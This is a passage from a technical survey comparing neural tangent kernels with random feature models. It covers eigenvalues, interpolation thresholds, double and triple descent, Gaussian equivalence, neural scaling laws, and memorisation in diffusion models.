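The NTK includes both contributions, which total 0.341, or 3.75 times the random feature model's value. The constant function gives both models a largest eigenvalue close to n/2π, so their condition numbers also differ by a factor of about 3.75. The ratio no longer depends on how rapidly the target oscillates. High-dimensional random inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, so this case resembles the first two-point example more than the circle.

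The NTK separates nearby inputs better than the random feature kernel, but its functions can also change more between them. If the weight vector has length 1, the function can change between two inputs 0.01 radian apart by at most 0.007 in the random feature model and 0.057 in the tangent model. Bietti and Mairal prove that a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs bounds this change for random features, but that no such bound exists for the NTK. They also compared the two kinds of kernel for convolutional networks on slightly deformed images of handwritten digits. As the deformation grew from zero, the distance from the original image tended to grow faster under the NTK.

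An even function needs only about d/2 bounded derivatives to have a finite norm under the NTK, compared with d/2 + 1 under K_a. Bietti and Mairal therefore expect the NTK to do better when data are plentiful, and suggest that a smoother kernel may do better when data are scarce. Faster training in directions with small eigenvalues does not help if those directions contain mostly noise.

### How many examples each model can fit

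The comparison so far has taken both kernels at their infinite-width limits. At finite width, the models differ in how many examples they can fit with arbitrary labels. A random feature model can fit m, the rank of its feature matrix, so its interpolation threshold is at m = n.

The tangent model has m(d + 1) weights, but for ReLU the output-weight features are linear combinations of the input-weight features. The rank is therefore at most md, and the model cannot reach the threshold until md is at least n.

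Montanari and Zhong prove that, for n random inputs on the sphere in d dimensions, a tangent model with m hidden units fits any labels exactly, with probability approaching 1, if md exceeds n times a power of log(md). In their simulations with d = 20 and ReLU, the Gram matrix stopped being singular and the training error dropped to zero almost exactly where md passed n. With 1,000 examples in 20 dimensions, the threshold is therefore 50 hidden units for the tangent model and 1,000 for random features, which is 1,000 trainable weights in both cases.

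The CIFAR10 network with 512 hidden units illustrates the difference. It has 2,352 input values and ten outputs, so fitting 50,000 images exactly imposes 500,000 equations. The tangent model passes this count easily, and by counting alone about 210 hidden units would do, against about 50,000 with a frozen first layer. (Counting gives only a necessary condition, as real images are far from uniform on a sphere.)

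The tangent kernel also approaches its infinite-width limit at a smaller width than the random feature kernel does. Montanari and Zhong bound the relative error in the Gram matrix by about √(n/(md)), up to logarithms. In *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization*, Daniely (2019) obtains a similar gain for approximating a single function. Standard arguments for random features give a mean squared error of order ‖f‖²/m, where ‖f‖ is the function's norm under the kernel, and tangent features improve this to ‖f‖²/(md).

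The factor d depends on how the inputs are spread. Daniely assumes that the average of (u·x)² is at most R²/d for every unit vector u, and the error bound then contains an extra factor R². For the uniform distribution on the sphere, R is 1. If the inputs are instead spread evenly within an r-dimensional subspace, R² is d/r and the gain shrinks from d to r. Counting weights gives the same result, because moving w_j at right angles to the subspace does not change any output, which leaves mr useful weights. Pixels in images are strongly correlated, so the gain there is probably much smaller than the number of pixels.

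A threshold for the tangent model does not automatically apply to the trained network. However, Daniely proves that stochastic gradient descent on the network itself, with a width of order n/d up to logarithmic factors, correctly classifies a fraction 1 − ε of n random points with random labels. This takes on the order of n/ε² steps, so classifying every point correctly takes about n³ steps. The proof uses a non-standard initialisation in which hidden units come in pairs that cancel and the output weights start at ±B for a large B. This makes the kernel proportional to K_w + K_a/B², so nearly all the learning happens in the first layer. Daniely leaves the usual initialisation as an open question.

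Montanari and Zhong prove a similar result for exact fits, with a smooth activation and fixed output weights. If the factor in front of the sum is large enough, the trained network is close to the minimum-norm fit of the tangent model once md exceeds n by a polylogarithmic factor. With a factor of ordinary size, the theorem requires md to be well above both n² and n⁵/d⁴. For n = 1,000 and d = 100, the second condition is stricter and requires more than 100,000 hidden units, while the tangent model can fit the data with roughly 10. Montanari and Zhong expect better proofs to close this gap.

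Moving the features substantially would not raise the capacity by much. Montanari and Zhong show that a network whose weights are not extremely large cannot fit much more than md random labels, up to a logarithmic factor, with a reasonable margin.

### When the full network follows the random feature model

Some theorems state that a fully trained network behaves like a random feature model, even though the two-point example gives them different speeds at any width. The best known is Theorem 3.3 of E and colleagues. It uses the setting of their convergence theorem, with no factor in front of the sum, output weights starting at ±β and one learning rate. The comparison is with a random feature model that starts from the same weights. For β ≤ 1, and at widths of order n²/λ⁴ or more, the theorem states that with high probability

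|f(x) − f_RF(x)| ≤ (C/λ_a) (1/√m + β + √m β³)

for all unit inputs x and at all times. Here f is the fully trained network, f_RF is the random feature model, C depends only on the failure probability, and λ_a is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width random feature Gram matrix divided by n.

The proof writes each model's output as its initial value minus an integral of kernel times error, then subtracts one output from the other. The kernels differ by roughly β², the weight of the first layer's part, plus a small term for the movement of the weights. This makes the errors that drive training differ too, and the proof bounds their difference in the same way. Both effects on the gap between the outputs are proportional to the initial error, which is about 1 + √m β because the untrained network's output grows like √m β. Multiplying β² by √m β gives the term √m β³.

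The bound vanishes as the width grows if β shrinks faster than m^(−1/6). At a width of one million, the bracket is 0.002 for β = 1/√m, 0.06 for β = m^(−1/4) and 1.1 for β = m^(−1/6). However, with weights of unit length, λ_a is at most 1/(2dn), so for 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions the factor multiplying the bracket is at least 200,000. The theorem is useful for identifying the limit, but it does not guarantee that a particular network is close to it.

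The condition on β is partly due to the large initial output. If training starts from zero output, for instance by subtracting a frozen copy of the network, the initial error no longer grows with √m β. The same argument should then work as long as β tends to zero.

This is consistent with the NTK results, because the learning rates are different. With β = 1/√m, the usual size in the standard parameterisation, a very wide network follows K_a if all weights share one learning rate, and K_a + K_w if it uses the layerwise rates given earlier. In the two-point example at 90°, the network with layerwise rates has reached 0.99 on the first input at time 5.5, while the network with a single rate has reached 0.85, the same as the random feature model. Widening the network does not remove this difference.

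The width at which a network's first layer stops mattering depends on the size of the inputs. In the setting of E and colleagues, unit-length weights make K_a smaller by a factor of d, so at x = x' the first layer's part of the kernel is β²d times the output layer's, which is d/m times when β = 1/√m. The ratio is the same in ordinary code, where the inputs have length about √d and the first-layer weights have variance 1/d. The 512-unit CIFAR10 network has d/m = 4.6, so in the standard parameterisation its first layer would contribute most of the initial kernel. The theorem describes widths far above d, so it does not apply to such a network.

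### The two models side by side

The table assumes ReLU, unit inputs, the factor 1/√m and the same learning rate for all trained weights.

| | Random feature model | Network in the NTK parameterisation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | m output weights | all m(d + 1) |
| Kernel | K_a | K_a + K_w |
| Exactness of the linear description | exact at every width | approximate, improving with width |
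| Decay rate, two inputs at 90° with opposite labels | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Smallest eigenvalue, two inputs a small angle θ apart | θ²/4 | θ/2π |
| Condition number at θ = 0.1 | 408 | 95 |
| Eigenvalues for even degree k on the sphere | k^(−d−2) | k^(−d) |
| Smallest eigenvalue, random inputs in many dimensions, n between d and d² | 0.091 | 0.341 |
| Width needed to fit n random examples | about n | about n/d for the tangent model; theorems for the network itself usually ask for more |

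## Predicting test error with random features

The test error of the random feature model can be calculated exactly at every width, which is one of the main reasons to use it as a prototype for larger networks. Ordinary linear regression is less suitable because it has one weight per input dimension, so enlarging the model also changes the data. In a random feature model, the width m can grow while the inputs, the labels and n stay the same.

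As m grows, the test error often falls, rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, and falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Belkin and colleagues described this pattern in 2019 in several kinds of model, including random forests. Mei and Montanari (2020) derived the whole curve for random features in *The generalization error of random features regression*.

### The setting

The inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere in d dimensions. The labels are a linear function of the input plus noise of variance τ². The linear function has mean square 1, so a model that always predicts zero has a test error of 1. The first-layer weights are also uniform on a sphere, of radius √d if the inputs have unit length, which in high dimensions is almost the same as drawing them from a normal distribution with variance 1. The output weights minimise

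(1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² + (λ/d) ‖a‖²

where λ now stands for the strength of the ridge penalty. (For the summed loss used earlier, this is a penalty of ½(λn/d)‖a‖².) Mei and Montanari let m, n and d go to infinity together, with m/d and n/d fixed. The test error then converges to a number that depends on these two ratios, λ, τ² and the activation.

The activation enters through three averages over a standard normal variable z:

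μ₀ = E[σ(z)], μ₁ = E[zσ(z)], μ*² = E[σ(z)²] − μ₀² − μ₁²

The coefficients μ₀, μ₁ and μ* measure the constant part of σ, its linear part and the remainder. For ReLU, μ₀ is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, μ₁ is ½, and μ*² is 0.091, which appeared earlier as the smallest eigenvalue for high-dimensional random inputs.

The constant part has no effect on the limiting error. If λ is zero, the activation affects this error only through the ratio ζ = μ₁²/μ*², which is π/(π − 2) = 2.75 for ReLU. The paper's introduction defines ζ this way, but its full formulas use ζ for μ₁/μ*, which is 1.66 for ReLU.

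### A nonlinear feature as a linear one plus noise

The reason so little of the activation survives is that, in high dimensions, w_j·x behaves like a standard normal variable, so each feature splits into

σ(w_j·x) = μ₀ + μ₁ w_j·x + remainder

The remainder has mean zero and mean square μ*², and is uncorrelated with the linear part. It is a fixed function of x, but it looks like noise because the remainders of different features are almost uncorrelated. The cosine between two random weight vectors is of order 1/√d. The remainders contain no linear terms, so the correlation between two of them is of order 1/d, the square of the cosine.

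Mei and Montanari prove that replacing the remainders with independent normal noise of variance μ*² does not change the limiting test error. This substitution, known as Gaussian equivalence, turns a nonlinear problem into linear regression with normally distributed features.

The infinitely wide model is then easy to understand. Write X for the n × d table of unit-length inputs. Apart from the constant part, the Gram matrix is in effect

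K = μ₁² XXᵀ + μ*² I

A multiple of the identity in a Gram matrix acts like a ridge penalty. So even when λ is zero, the model performs the same as ridge regression on the raw inputs with a penalty of μ*²/μ₁² = 1/ζ = 0.36 for ReLU. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularisation.

### The peak

Without a penalty (λ → 0), their formulas simplify. Let A(s) be the positive solution of

ζA² + (1 + ζ(s − 1))A = 1

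The test error, measured against the noiseless target, is

A(m/d) · n/(n − m) + τ² m/(n − m) for m < n

E_∞ + [A(n/d) + τ²] · n/(m − n) for m > n

where E_∞ is the error of the infinitely wide model. The first line is the usual result for least squares. A(m/d) is the error that the best possible output weights would leave, and fitting them to only n examples multiplies it by n/(n − m). For ReLU and n = 3d the formulas give:

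| m/n | Test error, no label noise | Test error, τ² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 6.13 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.26 |
| infinite | 0.028 | 0.19 |

Mei and Montanari simulated the noiseless case with n = 3d at several values of d, averaging 20 runs for each point. They used a negligible penalty, λ = 10⁻⁸, and a larger one, λ = 10⁻³. The simulated errors agreed closely with the theoretical curve in both cases, including the peak at m = n.

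The peak occurs even without label noise. In the simplest models of linear regression, the bias (the error that remains after averaging over the label noise) varies smoothly through the threshold, and only the variance (the error due to the noise) diverges. With random features both diverge, because the same factor multiplies A(n/d) and τ². The bias here is not averaged over the random first layer or the training inputs, so it includes error caused by the particular draw of each.

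The peak in test error comes from the very small eigenvalues of the Gram matrix already seen in training, which require very large output weights. In the calculations, the squared norm of the output weights rises until m = n and then falls, even though the number of weights keeps growing. Stopping gradient descent early avoids most of the peak.

More data can also make the model worse. With m = 3d and no noise, raising n from 1.5d to 2.7d increases the test error from 0.45 to 1.50, because it brings the model close to the threshold.

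The theorem fixes λ > 0 while the dimensions grow and only then lets λ go to zero. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the minimum-norm fit has the same limiting error.

### How much penalty is best

For ridge regression on the raw inputs, the best penalty equals the noise variance τ² in these units. The infinitely wide ReLU model already has a built-in penalty of 0.36. If τ² is smaller than this, the built-in penalty is too strong, and adding more only increases the error. The best choice is then λ → 0, which fits the training data almost exactly. If τ² is larger, the best extra penalty is

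λn/d = μ₁²τ² − μ*²

The switch happens when the signal-to-noise ratio 1/τ² equals ζ, or 2.75 for ReLU. Mei and Montanari give a longer expression for this critical ratio that seems to depend on n/d, but it reduces to ζ. (Their formal proposition prints the two cases the wrong way round. The surrounding text and the plots have them right.)

Tuning the penalty reduces the error much more far below the critical ratio than near it. With n = 3d and τ² = 0.5, tuning lowers the error of the infinitely wide model only from 0.189 to 0.186. With τ² = 5, it lowers the error from 1.64, which is worse than predicting zero, to 0.65.

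A well-chosen penalty also removes the peak. Mei and Montanari evaluated their formula for n = 10d, choosing the best λ separately at each width, and the error fell steadily as m grew. They expect the same in other models but have no general proof. A fixed penalty lowers the peak but may not remove it. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) shows that the error at m = n grows like 1/√λ as λ shrinks, so a penalty 100 times smaller makes the peak about ten times higher.

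In all the cases that Mei and Montanari plotted for a fixed λ, the lowest error was at infinite width, but this comparison is only with narrower random feature models. The infinitely wide model is a ridge regression on the raw inputs, so it cannot beat a tuned ridge regression with just d weights. Without noise and with n = 3d, ordinary least squares on the raw inputs finds the linear target exactly, while the infinitely wide random feature model still has an error of 0.028.

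The nonlinearity does not help with nonlinear targets in this regime either. A quadratic function of 100 inputs has 5,050 second-order coefficients, far too many to learn from 300 examples. The model learns only the linear part of the target, and the rest acts as label noise. Mei and Montanari tested this with n = 300, d = 100 and the linear target x₁, to which they added either noise of variance 0.5 or one of two nonlinear terms with the same variance, (x₁² − 1)/2 and x₁x₂/√2. The three error curves were very close. Their theorem covers random nonlinear terms, so the agreement for these fixed terms is an experimental result.

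### Other losses

The calculation above relies on the squared loss having an explicit solution, Kα = y. Classification usually uses other losses, such as the logistic loss, which have no such solution. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved that Gaussian equivalence still holds for a broad class of smooth convex losses and penalties. The training and test errors of the nonlinear model have the same limits as those of the linear model with noise, again with m, n and d growing in proportion.

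Hu and Lu's proof replaces the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones, one training example at a time, and bounds the change in the minimum training loss at each step. The total change vanishes as m grows. The bound works because the model's output, a weighted sum of many weakly correlated features, is close to a normal variable. To find the test error, they add two small terms to the training loss and differentiate the minimum loss with respect to the sizes of these terms.

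The theorem requires an odd activation with three bounded derivatives, such as tanh, so it excludes ReLU. Hu and Lu regard this as a limitation of the proof. When they simulated ReLU features with the squared loss, d = 200 and n = 600, the errors of the nonlinear and Gaussian models were already very close. The errors were also very close for tanh features with the logistic loss.

### Formulas for any data distribution

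Real data rarely come with an obvious ratio n/d, and their inputs are not uniform on a sphere. Defilippis and colleagues give a formula without d in it. It needs the eigenvalues s_k of the random feature kernel under the input distribution, and the coefficients c_k of the target in the matching eigenfunctions. For λ → 0, the central quantity is the number ν that solves

Σ_k s_k/(s_k + ν) = the smaller of m and n

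A term in this sum is close to 1 if s_k is much larger than ν and close to 0 if it is much smaller. So ν works as a cut-off: the model can learn roughly as many eigenfunctions as the smaller of m and n, beginning with those that have the largest eigenvalues. At infinite width the test error is

[Σ_k c_k² (ν/(s_k + ν))² + τ²] / (1 − T/n) − τ², where T = Σ_k (s_k/(s_k + ν))²

The numerator contains the part of the target below the cut-off and the label noise. Dividing by the denominator increases both, because fitting n examples with about as many effective features amplifies their effect on the test error. The same expression holds for kernel regression in general, so the eigenvalues of K_a + K_w give the prediction for the infinitely wide NTK.

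At finite m and n, the relative error of the formula is typically of order 1/√n + 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors. Because the error is relative, the prediction stays useful even when the test error is very small. The formula includes the result of Mei and Montanari as a special case. It matched simulations on 300 clothing images from FashionMNIST with the smooth activation erf.

The proof needs λ > 0 and an assumption about how strongly sums over the eigenfunctions concentrate around their averages. Defilippis and colleagues acknowledge that many nonlinear settings violate this assumption, though they expect further work can extend the proof to inputs and weights on a sphere. Where the assumption fails, the formula is a well-tested approximation.

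Several papers extend this approach. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) covers training sets enlarged with altered copies of the examples. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) studies a random feature model trained on the outputs of another. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) also studies a student model that learns from a teacher. It derives its formulas for Gaussian features and assumes they hold for ReLU on the sphere, so people still use Gaussian equivalence in some settings where it has not been proved.

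### Where Gaussian equivalence fails

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, found a setting in which Gaussian equivalence gives wrong answers. They let m and n grow like d², so that the model can learn quadratic functions, and compared two targets. One depends on the input x only through the projection u·x. The other is a random polynomial in all the input coordinates, with constant, quadratic and cubic parts of the same size. The Gaussian model makes the same predictions for both.

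With d = 50, 1,250 examples and ReLU features, those predictions were right for the random polynomial with every loss tested. For the single-direction target, they were right only when the training and test losses were both squared, and failed when training used the hinge loss, a common loss for classification, or when the test counted misclassified examples.

This happens because the fitted function for the single-direction target contains a multiple of (u·x)² − 1, whose distribution is strongly skewed. The Gaussian model replaces this term with a normal variable that has the same mean and variance. The replacement does not affect the squared loss, which depends only on means and covariances. But the number of misclassified examples depends on how often the output falls on the wrong side of zero, which is affected by the shape of the distribution. The random polynomial's quadratic part is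 a sum of small contributions from many directions, so its distribution is close to normal.

Wen and colleagues fix the model by keeping the few non-Gaussian terms that depend on the target's directions and replacing only the rest with Gaussian ones. They prove that this version correctly predicts training and test errors for a large class of targets and losses when m and n are of order d². The problem does not affect the squared-loss results in this section, but it may affect an analysis of classification that simply assumes Gaussian features.

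### The same calculation for the tangent kernel

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, carried out the corresponding calculation for the NTK of a one-hidden-layer network, again with m, n and d growing in proportion. They study regression with the empirical tangent kernel at initialisation. Gaussian equivalence applies to its K_a part as before. Its K_w part averages over md features, a number of order n², so its random fluctuations are too small to matter. For ReLU, its Gram matrix is in effect the one met earlier, ¼ XXᵀ + ¼ I. Training the first layer therefore adds a linear kernel on the raw inputs and a ridge penalty. At infinite width the full kernel becomes ½ XXᵀ + 0.341 I, apart from a constant part, and the model is a ridge regression on the raw inputs with a penalty of 0.341/0.5 = 0.68. For random features the penalty is 0.36. With a linear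 target and n = 3d, the test errors at infinite width are:

| Noise variance τ² | Random features | NTK | Best ridge regression on the raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.068 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.190 | 0.186 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.311 | 0.303 |

The random feature model has lower test error than the NTK when the labels are clean, but higher error when they are noisy. The NTK's kernel contains a larger multiple of the identity, which speeds up training but also shrinks the learned function more. When n is much larger than d, the error without noise is about 0.13 (d/n)² for random features and 0.46 (d/n)² for the NTK. With noise, both errors fall like τ²d/n, and the difference between the models becomes negligible.

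The extra kernel part also changes the curve at finite width. The tangent model's interpolation threshold is at a width of about n/d, so its main peak occurs at a much smaller width than that of random features. Adlam and Pennington found that the test error can then rise a second time, near m = n, and fall again, which they call triple descent. In one experiment with ReLU, n = 6,000 and d = 750, the first peak was near a width of 8 and the second near 6,000. Both peaks appeared in kernel regression with the tangent kernel and in networks trained by gradient descent.

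The second peak is a remnant of the peak in the random feature model. At m = n the K_a part of the Gram matrix is close to singular, but the K_w part adds a multiple of the identity, which keeps the eigenvalues of the sum away from zero. Adlam and Pennington confirmed this by lowering the initial variance of the output weights, to which K_w is proportional. As they did so, the small second peak grew into the tall one of the random feature model. Their experiments with finite networks used a variance of 1/8. The NTK parameterisation uses a variance of 1, which makes the added multiple of the identity eight times larger, so the second peak should be less visible.

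In most of the calculations, test error was lowest at infinite width, but with very noisy labels and a specially chosen activation, the best width lay between the two peaks. The formula is exact only for widths proportional to n, so it covers the second peak but not the first. The evidence for the first peak is experimental.

Near the second peak, the formula describes regression with the initial kernel, and a trained network's error can deviate from it. In the experiment with 6,000 examples, gradient descent and kernel regression gave noticeably different errors, and the gap narrowed as the width grew. *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (Fan and Wang, 2020) studies the same regime, with widths proportional to n, in networks with any fixed number of layers. Its formulas for the eigenvalues at initialisation agree with the eigenvalues measured on CIFAR10 images, but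 Fan and Wang point out that both kernels change during training at these widths.

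## Modelling scaling laws and memorisation with random features

Researchers also use random feature models to explain the behaviour of much larger networks. They match quantities in the model to quantities in the network, then calculate whether an effect seen in the network also appears in the model. If it does, feature learning is not needed to produce it, because the model's features never change. But different mechanisms can produce the same curve, so evidence that the effect has the same cause in the network has to come from measurements on the network itself. The amount of such evidence differs between scaling laws, memorisation in diffusion models and weak-to-strong generalisation.

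### Measured scaling laws

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula for the loss of a large network. The usual form is

loss ≈ floor + A/(number of weights)^x + B/(amount of data)^y

where the floor is the loss that remains however large the network and the dataset become. In a 2022 study of language models known as Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated x = 0.34 and y = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points and found x = 0.35, with a data exponent that works out at 0.37. Outside language, *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) reports 0.81 and 0.57 for a model of single-cell data, and *Predict before you train* (2026) reports 0.23 and 0.06 for a model of particle jets.

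The exponents determine how best to divide computing power between weights and data. If training uses each example once, the compute C is proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data. The best split shrinks both error terms at the same rate, so the quantity with the smaller exponent should grow faster. In the single-cell fit, the amount of data should grow like C^0.59 and the number of weights like C^0.41.

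*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving the floor out of such fits can make an exponent look less than half its true size. The particle-physics fit includes a floor but gives only an upper bound on it, so its exponents are less certain than the others.

### Three limits on the error

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, use random features to explain why the exponents differ. In their model, the number of features m represents network size and gradient-flow time t represents the number of training steps. If every step uses fresh examples, t also represents the amount of data. The training set size n matters separately only when training reuses examples.

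The calculation starts from the eigenfunctions e_k(x) and eigenvalues s_k of the kernel at infinite width, and from the target's coefficients c_k in those eigenfunctions. Both follow power laws:

s_k ∝ k^(−q) and c_k² ∝ k^(−p)

The features of a finite model are random mixtures of the eigenfunctions:

φ_j(x) = Σ_k A_jk √s_k e_k(x)

For ReLU features on the sphere, A_jk is e_k(w_j), the k-th eigenfunction evaluated at the weights of unit j. Bordelon and colleagues replace these values with independent random numbers, a step similar to Gaussian equivalence.

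Each limited resource stops the model from learning eigenfunctions beyond the first k*. The loss is then roughly the part of the target beyond k*, which is proportional to k*^(−(p−1)).

- **Time.** Gradient flow learns the k-th eigenfunction at rate s_k, so by time t it has learned those with s_k t > 1. This gives k* ≈ t^(1/q) and a loss proportional to t^(−(p−1)/q).
- **Model size and data.** As in the previous section, the model can learn about as many eigenfunctions as the smaller of m and n. The loss is therefore proportional to m^(−(p−1)) when width is the limit and to n^(−(p−1)) when data are.

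For very easy targets, with p > 2q + 1, the exponents for model size and data stop growing at 2q, because most of the loss then comes from small errors in the eigenfunctions already learned. Bordelon and colleagues consider such targets rare in natural data.

In their simulations p is 1.5 and q is 1.25, which gives an exponent of 0.4 for time and 0.5 for size and data. Except for very easy targets, the time exponent is smaller than the other two, because q must exceed 1 for the eigenvalues to have a finite sum. With compute C = mt, the best choice is then

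t ∝ C^(q/(1+q)), m ∝ C^(1/(1+q)), loss ∝ C^(−(p−1)/(1+q))

Training time should therefore grow faster than the model, and the difference is larger when the eigenvalues fall quickly.

### The dynamical mean-field calculation

The cut-off argument gives the exponents but not the whole loss curve. For the curve, Bordelon and colleagues use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered systems. Let h_k be the error in the k-th coefficient of the learned function, divided by √s_k, so that the test loss is Σ_k s_k h_k². If the training loss is an average over the examples, gradient flow gives

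dh/dt = −(AᵀA/m)(ΨᵀΨ/n) h

where Ψ has one row per example, with entries √s_k e_k(x_i). With unlimited features and examples, the first bracket becomes the identity and the second a diagonal table of the s_k, so each h_k decays on its own at rate s_k. At finite m and n, the random matrices couple all the h_k.

*Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* explains how to uncouple them by adding one training example to a large system. The new example changes every weight slightly, and these changes feed back into the error on that example. Its error then has two parts:

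- The error that the old system would have made is a sum of many small independent terms, so it behaves like a normal variable at each moment.
- The feedback is a delayed response to the example's own earlier errors. It averages over so many terms that it is nearly the same for every example.

In a large system the new example is no different from the others, so this description applies to all of them. Adding one feature instead of one example gives a matching description for the features. The system then reduces to a separate equation for each h_k, with a noise term and a memory term that depends on past values of h_k. Both terms must agree with the averages computed from the solutions, and this condition determines them.

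A Fourier transform turns the memory into multiplication. On average, the share of h_k that training has not yet removed has the transform

H_k(ω) = 1/(iω + s_k R_n R_m)

Here R_n describes the delay due to limited data and R_m the delay due to limited width:

R_n = 1 − (1/n) Σ_k s_k R_n R_m/(iω + s_k R_n R_m)

R_m = 1 − (1/m) Σ_k s_k R_n R_m/(iω + s_k R_n R_m)

High frequencies ω describe early training. Both factors are then close to 1, so h_k decays like e^(−s_k t), with corrections of order 1/n and 1/m whatever the target. Low frequencies describe late training. If m < n, the product R_n R_m approaches iω/ν, and the last equation becomes

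Σ_k s_k/(s_k + ν) = m

This is the cut-off condition from the previous section. The effect of finite width therefore changes during training: it first scales as 1/m whatever the task, and later as a power of m that depends on the task. Bordelon and colleagues point to experiments in which real networks show the same change.

The equations also explain why, for the same compute, one larger model usually performs better than an average of several smaller ones. Averaging removes the variation caused by the random first layers, but every model in the average has the same unlearned share H_k, and only more features reduce it. The same equations explain why the test loss can rise during training even without label noise. This happens because the product of the two matrices in the equation for h is not symmetric. In the simplest case, with all eigenvalues equal and m = n below the number of eigenfunctions,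 the test loss grows like √t.

*Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) applies a related mean-field method to training with random noise added to the weights. For a target with equal weight on every feature, the best stopping time is (q − 1)/(qv), where v is the variance of the noise added per unit of time. Halving v doubles this time. If the loss is summed over the examples, the time does not depend on the number of examples or features. Simulations on synthetic data with 100 examples and 100 features agree closely with the formula.

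### Comparing the exponents with real networks

In the model, the ratio x/y equals q when each example is used once, except for very easy targets. The last row gives the model's predictions for an image classifier, based on measurements of its kernel.

| Network | Size exponent x | Data or time exponent y | Ratio x/y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, Chinchilla fit | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.2 |
| Language models, refitted | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
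| Single-cell model | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.4 |
| Particle-jet model | 0.23 | 0.06 | 3.8 |
| Linearised image classifier, predicted | 0.15 | 0.075 | 2.0 |

The refitted language-model ratio is below 1, which the model allows only for very easy targets, but it is within one standard error of 1. The model allows all the other ratios. This is only weak support, because p and q are free parameters and some choice of them fits any two exponents with a ratio above 1. A real test has to measure p and q separately and then predict the loss.

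Bordelon and colleagues predicted how loss falls with compute for convolutional residual networks that sorted CIFAR-5M images into animate and inanimate objects. The eigenvalues of the initial tangent kernel fell like k^(−2.0), and the part of the target outside the first k eigenfunctions fell like k^(−0.15). The predicted loss is therefore proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so halving the loss takes about a million times more compute. The linearised networks followed this prediction closely. Networks that learned features improved much faster with compute, and *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) extends the mean-field method to that case.

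Power laws and unequal exponents can thus arise without feature learning, but the initial kernel does not give the right exponents for a network that learns features. A power-law spectrum is one possible source of unequal exponents. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) instead derives them from sparsity in what the dataset reveals.

The link to random features is weaker still for language models, the case that made scaling laws famous. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that none of the rigorous analyses covers transformers or attention, which these models use. According to *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), no earlier theory could predict the exponents of a modern language model. The paper predicts the data exponent from two properties of text: how fast correlations between words fade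 with distance, and how fast the next word becomes more predictable as the context grows. Its formula has no adjustable parameters and matched small language models trained on two text collections.

### Memorisation in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, researchers add noise to real images and fit a network to predict the noise, which amounts to learning the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy images. With a finite training set, the exact minimiser of the loss is the score of the noisy training images, and a model that learned it would only reproduce the training images. But models trained on large datasets mostly produce new images, even when they have enough weights to memorise.

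Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when copying begins during training. They trained U-Nets, a common type of network for this task, on 128 to 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces, each 32 × 32 pixels. A network with 4 million weights reached its best image quality after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images n. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. No copies appeared until about 300n steps, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. By these figures, copying begins before image quality peaks only when n is below about 330.

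The onset of copying was proportional to the training set size n even when every step used the whole training set, so larger training sets do not delay copying merely because the network sees each image less often.

In the random feature version, the network has one output for each of the d input coordinates, and training changes only the output weights, which start at zero. The data are normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction, so the true score is −x. Learning this linear function stands for learning to generate good images, and fitting the score of the n training points stands for copying them. The noise has fixed variance Δ.

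Training is linear in the output weights, so the eigenvalues of the features' m × m correlation matrix, averaged over the training points and the added noise, set its speed. An eigenvalue λ corresponds to a rate proportional to Δ(d/m)λ. When m > n and both are much larger than d, the eigenvalues fall into three groups:

| Number of eigenvalues | Size | Effect of training along them |
|---|---|---|
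| d | of order m/d, independent of n | learns the true score |
| n | about v²m/n or more when m is much larger than n | fits the individual training points |
| the remaining m − n − d | a constant | none on the training or test loss |

Here v² measures how strongly the nonlinear parts of the features agree between two noisy copies of the same training point. Each training point contributes only 1/n of the average, which is why the second group shrinks as n grows. The first group trains in a time of order 1, and the second takes about

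(m/d)/(Δ v²m/n) = n/(dΔv²)

The width cancels, and the time to start memorising is proportional to n, as in the U-Nets. In simulations with d = 100, m = 6,400 and n between 400 and 3,200, the loss curves for different n nearly coincided once time was divided by the predicted memorisation time. If n exceeds m, the model has too few weights to memorise the training set, however long it trains.

Both times were inversely proportional to the width in the U-Nets, but in the random feature model they do not depend on the width m when m is large. The parameterisation may explain this difference, since wider networks train faster at a fixed learning rate when the sum has no 1/√m prefactor.

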